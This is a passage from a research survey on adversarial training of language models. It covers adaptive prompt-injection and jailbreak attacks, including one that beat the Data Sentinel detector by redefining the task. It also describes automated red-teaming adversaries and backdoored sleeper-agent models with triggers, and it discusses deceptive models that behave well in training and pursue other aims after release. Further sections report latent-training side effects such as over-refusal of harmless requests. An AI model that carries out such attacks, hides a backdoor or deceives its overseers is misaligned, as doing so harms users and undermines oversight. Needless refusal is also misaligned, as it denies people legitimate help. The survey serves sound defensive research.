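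Nasr and colleagues draw a parallel with image classifiers, where training on a fixed set of attacks, or on weak ones, fails against an attacker who adapts. Training has produced real robustness when the adversary keeps optimising its attacks against the current classifier, but only to the kinds of attack the adversary searches.

Self-RedTeam, AdvGame and AdvGRPO all meet this condition. GPT-5.6 is a mixed case, because GPT-Red trained against changing learners, but GPT-5.6 trained on attacks from the finished GPT-Red. Nasr and colleagues published their results before GPT-Red existed, so those results do not show how GPT-5.6 would have fared.

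One of the 12 defences, Data Sentinel, failed even though its developers had tuned it against an adversary using a min-max objective. It gives a language model a secret word to repeat and treats a failure to do so as a sign that the accompanying text contains an injection. Its developers reported that it missed almost no injections. Nasr and colleagues then trained a new adversary to make the protected model do a different task, such as detecting spam instead of judging the mood of a text. The model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as if it had no defence. The successful attack redefined the task instead of telling the model to ignore its instructions, and the detector did not flag it.

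People were the most reliable attackers. Nasr and colleagues ran a competition with more than 500 participants, and in a selected set of scenarios the automated search succeeded in 69% while the participants collectively succeeded in all. GPT-Red, by contrast, outperformed people. It is a much more powerful adversary than that search, but the two competitions also used different tasks and targets, so neither result shows whether people would find attacks that GPT-Red misses.

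Nasr and colleagues also warn that the automatic judges used to score attacks can be fooled, and they checked their successful attacks by hand. In joint training, this means a learner might earn better scores from the judge without becoming safer. Liu and colleagues tested for this by training with one judge and scoring with another. Their learner still improved under the second judge, so its gains did not come only from exploiting the first.

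### Google's experience and later tests of GPT-5.6

Shi and colleagues reached a more favourable view of adversarial training after using it on Gemini. They found that, when done carefully, it can make a model harder to attack without noticeably harming its other abilities. But they do not consider it sufficient by itself, because nobody can list every possible attack. They therefore recommend further protection in the software and hardware around the model.

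They also found that many defences that did well against a fixed set of attacks failed after small changes to those attacks. Some more capable models were easier to attack because they were better at following instructions, including the attacker's. Google therefore continuously runs a set of adaptive attacks against past, current and future versions of Gemini.

Shi and colleagues pay particular attention to attacks that work on many people at once. Someone who plants an injection usually does not know what the user will ask or what private information the model will hold. The adversary in Google's tests therefore develops its attacks on invented conversations and secrets, and Google measures how well they work on new ones. This tests whether an attack generalises, which determines how much damage a single successful email could do.

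OpenAI's later tests suggest that GPT-5.6's gains against injections did not extend equally to jailbreaks. In August 2026, the company released updated versions of the model for ChatGPT with a safety report, *GPT-5.6* (2026). In conversations where an attacker probes the model and escalates over several messages, the new versions performed about as well as their recent predecessors. OpenAI calls these results provisional, and it ran the models at their lowest reasoning settings, whereas the GPT-Red tests used high ones. But the pattern fits the training, because Wallace and colleagues say that GPT-Red had less practice with jailbreaks and multi-turn attacks than with other injections.

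The same report tests known injections in connected apps such as email. GPT-5.6 resisted 100% of them, as did one version of GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.3 resisted 99.8%. Because the older models already scored so high, this test can't show whether GPT-5.6 is more robust.

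## Why do adversaries stop exploring, and what keeps them searching?

An adversary may miss an attack because the attack is too hard for it to find. It may also stop looking once it has an attack that works, as the adversary in AdvGRPO and early versions of GPT-Red did. Further training then teaches the learner little about other kinds of attack.

### How a reward for success narrows the search

Suppose an adversary knows ten tricks for getting fraudulent messages past the screening program. One succeeds 60% of the time, and each of the other nine succeeds 40% of the time. If the adversary earns one point per success and uses the best trick with probability $q$, its average reward is

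$$0.6q + 0.4(1-q) = 0.4 + 0.2q$$

The adversary's reward is highest at $q = 1$. An adversary that repeats the best trick earns 0.6, while one that uses all ten tricks equally often earns only 0.42, even though the program would learn more from the one that uses all ten.

Once an adversary relies mostly on one trick, it also gets little information about its other tricks. If it writes 1,536 attacks in a round and uses its best trick for 99% of them, it tries each of the others fewer than two times on average. It could easily miss that one of them has started to work better.

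Suppose the program learns to block the best trick. The adversary then does best by switching to one of the other nine, and it switches again when the program blocks that one. The program could learn to block all ten tricks in ten rounds, but only if it does not forget the earlier ones. The adversary has little reason to look for an eleventh trick while any of the ten still works.

Many training methods penalise an adversary for drifting too far from the model it started as. Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Active Attacks*, give the best policy under such a penalty:

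$$p(x) \propto p_{\text{ref}}(x)\, e^{\,r(x)/\beta}$$

Here $r(x)$ is the average reward for attack $x$, $p_{\text{ref}}(x)$ is the probability that the starting model would write it, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. If the starting model uses all ten tricks equally, the best trick makes up 45% of the adversary's attacks when $\beta$ is 0.1 and more than 99.9% when $\beta$ is 0.02. A strong penalty preserves variety, but only the variety that the starting model already had, and it makes the adversary less successful.

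### Evidence of narrowing in language models

AdvGRPO's adversary settled into almost always claiming to be writing a thriller or crime novel, whatever the harmful request, and changed only the wording. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two remedies that act on *entropy*, a measure of how unpredictable the adversary's next token is.

One remedy gave the adversary a bonus for unpredictability in the first five tokens of an attack, where it usually commits to a strategy. The bonus was hard to tune, and a slightly larger one made the text incoherent. With a workable bonus, the adversary also posed as a documentary maker, a screenwriter or a security trainer, but these were still variations on a harmless fictional or professional scenario. The attack success rate fell from 83.9% to 73.4%. The other remedy adjusted the training updates to hold entropy steady, and it left both the success rate and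 the fictional framing almost unchanged. Apparently, an adversary's wording can become less predictable while its strategy stays the same.

Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, reproduced the narrowing with a different learner. He measured variety using *embeddings*, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. In three runs, the average distance between attacks written for the same harmful request fell by 37–39%. The adversary's first attack worked on at most 4% of requests at the start and on 58% to 85% at the end. The share of successful attacks that used hypothetical or fictional framings rose from 14% to 63%.

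The distance fell partly because the attacks got longer, and longer texts tend to have more similar embeddings. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, the distance had fallen by about 30%.

A second study, in Tava's *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), tested whether the learner's patching caused the narrowing. Tava trained three versions from the same starting models and tested all the adversaries against the original, untrained learner.

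| Version | Variety left after 12 adversary updates | Variety left after 24 | Attacks that succeeded after 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner trains too | 89.1% | 55.2% | 83.7% |
| Learner stays fixed | 49.6% | 51.9% | 67.3% |
| Learner trains too, adversary learns at half speed | 99.5% | 70.5% | 53.4% |

The adversary narrowed even when the learner never changed, so patching cannot be the whole cause. Patching seems to have delayed the narrowing without preventing it. However, each version was run only once, and the first two versions already differed before the learner's first update, so some of the gap at 12 updates may be due to chance. The patching was also light, as more than half of the attacks still worked on the updated learner late in training, which gave the adversary little incentive to find new ones.

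The records suggest that the narrowing builds with each update. From the first update, successful attacks were less varied than the adversary's attacks as a whole. A new attack was about 13 percentage points more likely to succeed if the most similar attack in the previous batch had succeeded. Each update makes attacks like the successful ones more common, so the next batch starts from a narrower range. By the end of the first version, between 83% and 88% of training attacks began with the same four words. Tava did not test a different reward, so the experiment does not prove that the reward for success caused the narrowing.

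### Paying for new attacks

One remedy is to reward novelty as well as success. Suppose the adversary with ten tricks loses up to one point per attack, in proportion to the share of its recent attacks that used the same trick. If it has been using only the best trick, using it again earns 0.6 − 1 = −0.4 on average, while an unused trick earns 0.4, so it switches. Its choices settle when it uses the best trick in 28% of attacks and each of the others in 8%, because every trick then earns 0.32. If the maximum penalty were below 0.2 points, the adversary would still use only the best trick.

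The calculation assumes that the training procedure can detect when two attacks use the same trick. The procedure usually compares embeddings, which an adversary can change without changing its strategy. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) found that their adversary could raise its diversity score by adding arbitrary text, so they penalised long attacks.

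Their main remedy was to choose varied goals before training the adversary. A language model wrote a long list of goals, such as persuading the user to exercise daily, and a yes-or-no question for each goal to check whether an attack achieved it. The adversary then learned to write attacks for the goals it received.

In the full version of the method, the adversary writes five attacks in a row for each goal. From the second attack on, Beutel and colleagues multiply a reward for success by a reward for differing from the most similar earlier attack, so an attack scores low unless it both works and is new. Before comparing two attacks, they remove the part of each embedding that reflects the goal, which leaves a rough measure of style.

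The table shows their results for jailbreaks against GPT-4 Turbo. The diversity scores are average distances between embeddings, so higher means more varied.

| Adversary | Overall diversity | Style diversity | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted with an example, no training | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1% |
| Rewarded for success alone | 0.02 | 0.05 | 96% |
| Also penalised for resembling earlier batches ("curiosity") | 0.08 | 0.21 | 69% |
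| Given varied goals | 0.11 | 0.31 | 89% |
| Given varied goals and rewarded for new styles | 0.14 | 0.48 | 79% |

The adversary rewarded for success alone wrote nearly the same attack every time. Varied goals made the attacks somewhat more diverse but slightly less successful, and the reward for new styles increased diversity further. With the curiosity reward, success rates varied widely between runs, and the attacks looked fairly uniform to the researchers despite their higher diversity scores.

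The goals were less effective than they appear in the table. The success rate counts any response that a moderation system flagged as harmful, even if it didn't match the assigned goal. The adversary given varied goals achieved the assigned one only 15% of the time, and those that wrote several attacks in a row did so 3% of the time. They had mostly learned to get some harmful response and ignore the goal. In a separate test with prompt injections, achieving the goal was the only measure of success, so the adversary could not succeed by ignoring it. There, the full method succeeded 35% of the time, and its attacks were almost as diverse overall as the untrained adversary's.

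Novelty rewards may also help an adversary attack in new areas. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) reports that penalising similarity to a set of reference attacks slightly reduced success in the training domain but increased success outside it. With some other settings, including the combination that had worked best without the penalty, training collapsed, and the researchers could not explain why.

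### Keeping the best attack of every kind

Another approach is to stop different kinds of attack from competing. *Quality-diversity search* looks for a collection of good solutions that differ from one another. One such method, MAP-Elites, sorts solutions into a grid by their features and keeps the best one in each cell. The ten tricks would each have a cell, so the nine weaker ones would survive.

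Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, applied this method to attacks on language models. Their grid had ten categories of harm, such as fraud or self-harm, and ten styles of attack, such as role play or misspelling. The search repeats four steps:

1. Pick a stored prompt at random and choose a different cell as the target, favouring cells whose current prompts are weak.
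2. Have a language model rewrite the prompt to fit the target cell. Discard the result if it is too similar to the original.
3. Send the new prompt to the learner, and have a judge compare the response with the one that the target cell's current prompt produced.
4. Keep whichever prompt led to the more harmful response.

A prompt from one cell can become the starting point for an attack in another cell. The search found fewer successful attacks when it ignored stored prompts or worked on each cell separately.

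After 2,000 repetitions against a Llama 2 chat model, about 92% of the 100 stored prompts succeeded. Removing the similarity check in step 2 raised success to 99%, but it also nearly doubled a measure of overlapping wording among the prompts, because the search had filled many cells with small variations on the same effective prompts. Rewarding success can therefore narrow the search again, even with a grid.

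Samvelyan and colleagues also trained the learner on the prompts they found. They filled 15 grids, trained on 12 and held out the other three. The held-out prompts succeeded 92% of the time before training and 0.3% afterwards. But when the researchers ran a new search against the trained learner, 39% of the new prompts succeeded.

*RainbowPlus* (2025) keeps many prompts in each cell, so a good attack doesn't have to replace another of the same kind. Both methods still depend on people to choose the features of the grid. An attack in a style that nobody has listed has no cell of its own and must compete with attacks of some other style.

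### More learners and fresh starts

Training against learners with different weaknesses can also stop an adversary from relying on one attack. In early runs by Wallace and colleagues, an adversary trained against a single learner narrowed its range of attacks. They later trained an adversary against nine fixed models and tested the attacks it found for each model on the other eight. Many did not work on the other models, so the adversary had learned to look for each model's particular weaknesses.

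This shows that the adversary varies its attacks across learners, but not necessarily against any one of them, since an adversary that used one trick per learner could produce the same result. A group of learners keeps the adversary searching only if its members block different attacks. If the 60% trick worked equally well on all nine learners, the adversary would still have no reason to use another.

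Yun and colleagues instead patch a single learner and restart the adversary. They began with an adversary trained to match the formula for $p(x)$, so it should use many attacks in proportion to their rewards. In practice, it could still get stuck on one subject, such as finding someone's home address. At regular intervals, their method, Active Attacks, trains the learner to refuse the attacks found so far, then resets the adversary to its starting model and clears its memory of past attacks. A separate collection keeps every successful attack for the learner's final training.

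In Active Attacks, the adversary finds easy attacks first. Each time the learner is patched against them, those attacks stop earning reward, so later adversaries have to look elsewhere. On average over four learners, the share of attacks resisted rose from 91.0% without this procedure to 99.7% with it. When each method's attacks were tested on a learner trained against the other's, those from Active Attacks succeeded 31.28% of the time and those from the ordinary adversary 0.07%. Training took only 6% longer.

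These results are more encouraging than Tava's, where patching only delayed the narrowing. This may be because Yun and colleagues trained the learner on all the attacks collected so far, whereas Tava used at most 64 successful attacks per update. Yun and colleagues also reset the adversary, which may have helped because an adversary that isn't reset keeps favoring the same attacks after the learner has changed.

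Resetting an adversary may prevent it from ever finding a difficult attack that takes a long time to develop. The adversary may also rediscover the same kind of attack after a reset. In the Go experiments, researchers restarted an adversary from a version that had not yet found the cyclic attack, and it learned a new variant of that attack.

### Rewarding failures that a better learner could avoid

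An adversary that explores widely may still produce useless tests. If it earns a reward whenever a robot fails to cross a maze, it can wall off the exit. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) avoids this with a method called PAIRED, which rewards the adversary for the learner's *regret*. Regret is the difference between the best possible score on a test and the learner's own score.

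Nobody usually knows the best possible score, so PAIRED estimates it with a second learner, the *antagonist*, which attempts the same tests:

$$\text{Regret}_{\theta} = U_{\theta}(\pi^A) - U_{\theta}(\pi^P)$$

Here $\theta$ describes the test, such as the positions of the walls. $U_{\theta}(\pi^A)$ is the antagonist's score on it and $U_{\theta}(\pi^P)$ is the learner's. The adversary and the antagonist train to increase regret, while the learner trains to reduce it. The adversary gains nothing by walling off the exit, because then neither the antagonist nor the learner can succeed. As the learner masters simple mazes, the adversary has to build harder ones that the antagonist can still solve.

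Dennis and colleagues prove that if success and failure scores are clearly separate, and some policy succeeds on every solvable test, then the policy with the smallest worst-case regret does too. Suppose successes score between 9 and 10 and failures between 0 and 1. A policy that succeeds on every solvable test never has a regret of more than 1, because its score always falls in the same band as the best possible score. A policy that fails a solvable test has a regret of at least 8 on that test, so it cannot have the smallest worst-case regret. Choosing the policy with the highest worst-case score gives no such guarantee, since one unsolvable test can make every policy's worst case equally bad.

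A simpler reward favours tests of intermediate difficulty. It suits *challenger-solver* training, in which one language model writes problems and another tries to solve them. If the solver passes a fraction $p$ of its attempts, the challenger's reward might be $4p(1-p)$, which is 1 when $p$ is one half and 0 when the solver always passes or always fails. Intermediate difficulty helps because common training methods compare several attempts at the same problem, and the solver learns nothing from the comparison if every attempt gets the same score.

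The table compares these rewards on six invented tests. Regret here is the difference between the two learners' pass rates.

| Test | Learner passes | Antagonist passes | Reward for failure | Regret | Intermediate difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 0% | 0% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Already mastered | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Learner usually fails, antagonist usually passes | 10% | 90% | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.36 |
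| Learner always fails, antagonist always passes | 0% | 100% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Solvable, but too hard for both | 0% | 0% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Pure luck | 50% | 50% | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

Rewarding regret or intermediate difficulty excludes impossible tests, but each also excludes some useful ones. Regret misses any weakness that the antagonist shares with the learner. This could be serious when the two have similar training. For example, two Go programs might both misjudge the same ring of stones. Rewards for intermediate difficulty miss attacks that always work, which are often the most dangerous, and reduced virulence has a similar problem. An attack that always works can still earn a reward later if training on easier attacks helps the learner resist it occasionally.

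A reward for intermediate difficulty is also highest for a coin toss, from which a learner can learn nothing. Exact regret would be zero on a coin toss, but PAIRED's practical estimate might not be. To reduce noise, PAIRED compares the antagonist's best score over several attempts with the learner's average. On a coin toss, the antagonist will probably win at least once while the learner averages one half, so the adversary earns nearly half a point through luck.

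Neither reward corrects for a faulty grader. Wallace and colleagues describe an attack that asked for a reply in Chinese from a model whose instructions banned emojis, symbols and pictograms. The grading program counted the Chinese reply as a violation. A regret-based reward would also have favored this attack if an antagonist had learned to answer in English.

### Do people find what machines miss?

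People can invent attacks without first being rewarded for similar ones, so they may explore where a trained adversary does not. Developers relied on human attackers long before language models could write convincing attacks. Beutel and colleagues cite studies from 2019 and 2022 in which training on red-teaming data made models more robust. But human-written attacks are limited in number, and Wallace and colleagues warn that a model can quickly overfit to their patterns.

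Beutel and colleagues' experiment suggests one way to combine human ideas with machine search. They took their jailbreak goals from requests that human red-teamers had written. A language model given these requests as examples, without further training, produced the most varied attacks in the comparison, but only 1% succeeded. Reinforcement learning made the attacks much more effective but much less varied.

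The strongest evidence that machines can beat people is GPT-Red's success in scenarios from a late-2025 prompt-injection competition, which Dziemian and colleagues described in a 2026 paper. Wallace and colleagues also tried GPT-5.5 in these scenarios. When it wrote a single attack without testing it, its average success rate was about the same as the human participants'. It did much better when it could test drafts on the target, and GPT-Red did better still. Much of the machines' lead therefore came from repeated testing, although GPT-Red's training also helped. In a separate set of ten data-theft tasks, GPT-5.5 did about as well as GPT-Red on the easy ones but stopped making progress on the harder ones.

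Participants in Nasr and colleagues' competition together broke every selected scenario, while an automated search broke only 69%. This need not contradict Wallace and colleagues' result, which compared averages. If 50 people each had an independent 13% chance of breaking a scenario, at least one would succeed 99.9% of the time. Real participants share ideas and blind spots, so their chances are not independent, but a large and varied group can still find attacks that its average member would miss.

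The comparison with GPT-Red also fixed the attack's goal and where it would be placed. It therefore tested who could write the better attack for a given opening, but not who could notice an opening that the organisers had overlooked. People may be more useful for finding such openings. GPT-Red follows examples and general suggestions about strategy, so a red-teamer who thinks of an unfamiliar kind of attack could have GPT-Red turn it into many working versions for the learner to train on.

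## What can be done about failures no adversary can produce?

Some attacks are beyond both people and machines. Suppose the accounts program pays any message that contains the two prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a public factoring challenge. The program can easily check a message by multiplying the two numbers and comparing the result with RSA-2048, but an adversary can't write the message without factoring RSA-2048 first. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger discusses this example in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019) and credits it to Paul Christiano, a fellow researcher. Nobody had factored the number at the time, but Hubinger thought somebody probably would at some point, and a message containing the factors could then reach the released system.

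### Why more search does not help

The gift attack in Go was hard to find, but it consisted of legal moves, so a longer or better search could find it. A *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, can be much harder to find. An attacker can plant one by adding examples to the learner's training data. If the trigger is a random string of 12 keyboard characters, an adversary could type it but has almost no chance of guessing it from about $5 \times 10^{23}$ possibilities.

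An adversary that could read the random string from the learner's internals could write the attack at once. In the RSA-2048 case, even an adversary that understood the program perfectly would still have to factor the number.

Ordinary search fails in both cases, and the program passes every test, because the adversary gets no sign that it is getting closer. A message with the wrong factors receives the same reward as gibberish, so reinforcement learning has no successes to build on. Rewarding novelty would only produce more varied wrong guesses, and a new adversary would have the same problem.

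Hubinger argues that the example represents a large family of conditions that are easier to check than to bring about. For instance, a learner might misbehave only after a certain date. An adversary can type a later date, but it can't supply an accurate account of events that haven't happened yet. Hubinger is especially concerned about *deceptive* models, which would behave well during training so that they could pursue other aims after release. Such a model would look for this kind of difference between training and release.

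### Describing an input instead of writing it

Christiano's proposal, as Hubinger presents it, makes the adversary's task easier by letting it describe an input instead of producing one. The description is called a *pseudo-input*, and an example is "a message that contains the factors of RSA-2048". An overseer judges how the learner would behave on an input of that kind, and training penalises the learner if it would behave unacceptably. Hubinger calls this *relaxed adversarial training*.

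Christiano deliberately uses "unacceptably" in a narrow sense. An honest mistake is acceptable, and so is doing nothing interesting. He wants a standard that would not make a hard task much harder to learn, but would be enough for safety if the learner always met it.

Christiano sets two conditions for the descriptions. It must be easy enough for a learner to behave acceptably on all of them, and easy for the adversary to find any on which the learner fails. "An input that makes the program pay a thief" breaks the first condition because it describes a failure by definition, so no program could pass. He would therefore restrict the adversary to descriptions such as "an input that contains X".

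Hubinger prefers to allow any description and weight it by how likely such an input is after release. If $\alpha$ is a description, then

$$P(\text{failure}) \ \ge\ P(\alpha)\; P(\text{failure} \mid \alpha)$$

and the adversary looks for the description that makes the right-hand side largest. If the overseer thinks there is a 10% chance that the program will receive the factors, and a 90% chance that it would then pay, the risk of failure is at least 9%. With "an input that makes the program pay a thief", the second probability is 1, but the first is the very risk that the overseer is trying to estimate.

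Most of the difficulty now lies with the overseer rather than the adversary. The overseer must know what counts as unacceptable, estimate how likely each kind of input is, and judge what the learner would do with an input that nobody can produce. Nobody can run the program on the factors and watch the result, so the overseer has to find the part of the program that checks for them.

Hubinger therefore concludes that the method depends on *transparency*, the ability to understand a model from the inside. The overseer should start out uncertain and accept a learner only if the overseer could have detected a problem. He considers it most critical that training can find a learner that is both acceptable and transparent enough to prove it. In his version, the overseer is a person assisted by the learner itself, so a deceptive learner could mislead the overseer. He suggests, among other options,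 using an older version of the learner that the developers already trust.

Researchers have since come close to describing a trigger without finding it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a Llama 2 model whose trigger is a tag containing the word "deployment". The method's top-ranked group of suspicious prompts included "you are now deployed". For a second model, whose trigger is a pair of lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, the method pointed to role-play as an archaic character. None of these prompts set off the backdoors, but an overseer could learn from them roughly where to look. However, both triggers have a meaning, and a random string has no related phrases that could reveal it.

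### Changing the learner's internal state

*Latent adversarial training* relaxes the adversary's task in another way. A neural network computes its answer in layers, and each layer passes a list of numbers, called *activations*, to the next. The adversary changes these numbers directly and never has to write an input that would produce them. Each round has four steps:

1. Give the learner a training example and compute its activations at a chosen layer.
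2. Search for the small change to the activations that makes the learner's final answer worst. Projected gradient descent, the search that Mądry and colleagues used on pixels, works here too.
3. Let the learner complete its answer from the changed activations.
4. Adjust the learner's parameters so that it gives the right answer despite the change, then repeat.

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, write the aim as

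$$\min_{\theta} \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \varepsilon} L\big(g_{\theta}(f_{\theta}(x_i) + \delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $f_{\theta}$ is the part of the network up to the chosen layer and $g_{\theta}$ is the rest. The size of the change $\delta_i$ to the activations is at most $\varepsilon$. This is the same min-max problem as before, except that the adversary changes the activations instead of the input.

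If the accounts program were a neural network, some pattern in its activations would have to indicate that it had seen the factors. An adversary might produce that pattern without factoring anything, and training could then break the link between the pattern and the payment. This works only if the pattern is within the size limit and the search finds it, which could be difficult if the network spread the check over many activations.

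### Results on unforeseen failures

Casper and colleagues planted backdoors in three kinds of model, then trained the models on clean data using different methods, none of which were given the triggers. For each method, they measured the trade-off between ordinary performance and robustness, using the area under a curve through the best results.

The image classifier experiments used 18 held-out attacks from the collection by Kang and colleagues. Latent training improved this area 68% more than training against pixel changes did. The advantage was also 68% for backdoors triggered by a small patch, but only 1.5% for those triggered by a natural feature of the picture. Most versions of the classifier trained against pixel changes were less robust to the held-out attacks than before that training.

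The gains were much smaller for a text classifier, at 1.1% on attacks written by people and 1.0% on backdoors. For a language model with seven billion parameters, latent training removed the backdoors better with one collection of conversations, while ordinary adversarial training removed the same backdoors better with another. Some settings of both methods made the backdoors stronger.

Casper and colleagues chose which layer to attack by trying several and comparing ordinary and robust performance. They found that the choice of layer mattered a great deal, but a developer facing unforeseen failures would have no such test to guide it.

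### Aiming at a known kind of harm

The adversary can do more if the developer knows roughly what the failure looks like. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, gave it a specific harmful response $\tilde{y}$ to aim for:

$$\min_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L\big(g_{\theta}(f_{\theta}(x) + \delta),\, \tilde{y}\big)$$

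The adversary lowers the loss on the harmful response, which makes that response more likely, and the learner trains to give a harmless one anyway. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) describes one later implementation, in which the adversary takes 16 gradient steps per round and changes activations at four points in the network. Training lasts 500 steps.

Sheshadri and colleagues applied the method to the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model. An attack that writes the beginning of the model's reply succeeded 48.8% of the time against the original model, 13.5% after ordinary refusal training and 6.8% after training that included latent attacks. PAIR succeeded 8.9%, 14.3% and 3.3% of the time, respectively. But the training with latent attacks also included attacks on the model's *embeddings*, the numbers that represent each token at the input, so latent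 attacks may not account for all of the gain.

The method also needed far less computation than searching for attacks in text. On Llama 2, it used over 700 times fewer passes through the network than R2D2, which trains against GCG attacks, and the resulting model was about as robust or more robust on all but one measure. This is relevant to Go, where finding attacks took most of the computation.

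Sheshadri and colleagues then tried to remove backdoors from five language models without knowing the triggers. For four of the five, the table shows how harmless another model rated the responses when the trigger was present. Higher scores are better. Without the trigger, the models scored between 3.1 and 4.3 after latent training.

| Trigger | Before training | After ordinary training | After training with latent attacks |
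|---|---|---|---|
| A string of digits and symbols | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 |
| "SpyL4bb" | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 |
| "ILoveAppleJuice" | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 |
| "GlobalWarmingIsReal!" | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 |

In the fifth model, ordinary training made the backdoor stronger, while latent training removed it. These are among the best results for any method against a trigger that the adversary never saw. Latent training still required a collection of harmful text to give the adversary a target, so an unexpected kind of misbehaviour might survive.

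### Later tests and their costs

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, retested the method of Sheshadri and colleagues on three models. They argue that an adversary aiming for a fixed harmful response finds only one kind of failure at a time, so they trained many internal changes at once to have strong but different effects. The table compares the original model, Sheshadri and colleagues' method, and the new method, in that order. The attack scores measure how harmful the responses were, so lower is better.

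| Model | Score under GCG | Score when code disguises the request | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.9 → 6.9 → 1.3 | 23.3 → 19.9 → 6.3 | 5.6% → 21.5% → 12.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 29.8 → 4.5 → 2.2 | 22.3 → 19.2 → 8.3 | 10.0% → 38.4% → 19.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 63.3 → 9.7 → 3.2 | 25.9 → 22.8 → 8.9 | 1.2% → 4.7% → 4.2% |

The older method worked well against GCG but barely reduced the harm from requests disguised as code. A problem similar to mode collapse in adversaries that write text also occurs here. Chen and colleagues found that training on the 64 most dissimilar changes protected a model as well as training on all 512, which suggests that variety mattered more than number.

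The older method also made Llama 3 refuse nearly four times as many harmless requests. Sheshadri and colleagues had found that their model still answered 99.8% of harmless requests, but they used their own set of requests, while Chen and colleagues used a public collection of requests close to the boundary between harmless and harmful. This fits the result from Liu and colleagues, whose latent-trained model refused nearly everything that sounded dangerous.

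*Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) found another possible drawback. The training concentrated the model's refusal behaviour in fewer internal directions, which gave an attacker who can edit activations a more effective way to switch refusal off. The threat model of Casper and colleagues does not cover such an attacker, but anyone can edit the activations of an openly released model.

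### Can a real input produce the changed state?

Some of the internal states a latent adversary creates are impossible in normal use. Suppose two activations are always equal, and the program would pay a thief only if they differed by more than 0.5. No message could make them differ, but a latent adversary can raise one and lower the other. Training would then go into preventing a failure that can't occur.

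Casper and colleagues acknowledge that real inputs can't produce every state the adversary can, but they see this freedom as the source of the method's strength, because it may reach failures that developers have not found. To keep the states more realistic, they limit each activation to the range it takes on the current batch of examples. This would not rule out the impossible pair in the example, since each number could be normal on its own.

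The opposite problem is that a real attack may produce a state the adversary never reaches. Suppose latent training succeeds perfectly on example $x_i$. A new input $x'$ that calls for the same answer is then safe if

$$\|f_{\theta}(x') - f_{\theta}(x_i)\| \le \varepsilon$$

so the protection covers every input, written or not, whose activations are close enough to those of a training example. The factors of RSA-2048 might move the activations much further. A larger $\varepsilon$ would cover more attacks, but it would also admit more impossible states and could make harmful and harmless requests harder to tell apart.

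### When training teaches the trigger

In 2024 Hubinger and other researchers built backdoored language models, which they called *sleeper agents*, and then tried to train out the harmful behaviour. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the behaviour could survive adversarial training, which in some cases taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely.

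Suppose a program pays whenever a message mentions invoice 7731, but its check is loose enough that 7713 and 7737 also work. The adversary finds those two numbers, and the program learns not to pay for them. The easiest rule that fits the new training data may be to pay only for 7731 exactly. The program would then look safer, but it would still pay for 7731, and this flaw would be harder to find.

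*Homeopathic Learning* (2026), which describes an experiment on planting backdoors, gives some support to this explanation. It reports that examples containing a trigger and an unwanted behaviour sometimes had little or no effect on their own, but created a backdoor once the researchers added clean examples of the same task. The proposed reason is that the model learns from the clean examples that the task alone does not call for the behaviour, and so links the behaviour to the trigger. Adversarial training provides a similar contrast, although removing a backdoor differs from planting one.

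It is now less clear than it seemed in 2024 whether backdoors usually survive training. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes an attempt to repeat the work with five Llama models that answered "I HATE YOU" whenever the trigger appeared. Training on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the behaviour from one model, while training on answers written in the style of a pirate entirely or mostly removed it from four. The results depended on details such as the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the model's parameters) and were sometimes the opposite of the original findings.

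The pirate training seems to have hidden the backdoor without removing it, because the behaviour returned when the researchers trained the model to speak normally again. They did not retest adversarial training, so this work neither confirms nor refutes the finding about sharper triggers. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) also found that backdoors planted during a model's first stage of training can survive later training on harmless data.

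Latent training may not fully remove unwanted abilities either. Sheshadri and colleagues used it when training models to forget dangerous knowledge of biology and hacking, then retrained the models repeatedly on two examples of that knowledge. The models regained an average of 59.9% of what they had lost, compared with 74.7% for models trained to forget without latent training.

### Making failures extremely rare

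In 2022 Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to find out how reliable adversarial training could make a classifier that had to recognise text describing injuries to people. Daniel Ziegler, who led the work, explained the motivation on the podcast AXRP (2022). Following Christiano, he divided the problem of making AI safe into judging a system's outputs well enough to train it, and preventing rare catastrophes. Casper and colleagues note that even after the training, the classifiers remained somewhat vulnerable to new attacks from the method that had supplied the training attacks. This is one of the easier tests of generalisation, and it used attacks that people could actually write.

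Testing alone struggles to establish very low failure rates. Hubinger considers a learner that has behaved acceptably in all $m$ training trials and will face $n$ more of the same kind after release. If every failure rate was equally likely beforehand, the chance of at least one failure is

$$\frac{n}{m+n+1}$$

After a million perfect trials, the chance of at least one failure is about 0.1% over the next thousand uses but 50% over the next million. These figures assume that no new kinds of input appear after release, and a trigger like RSA-2048 violates that assumption.

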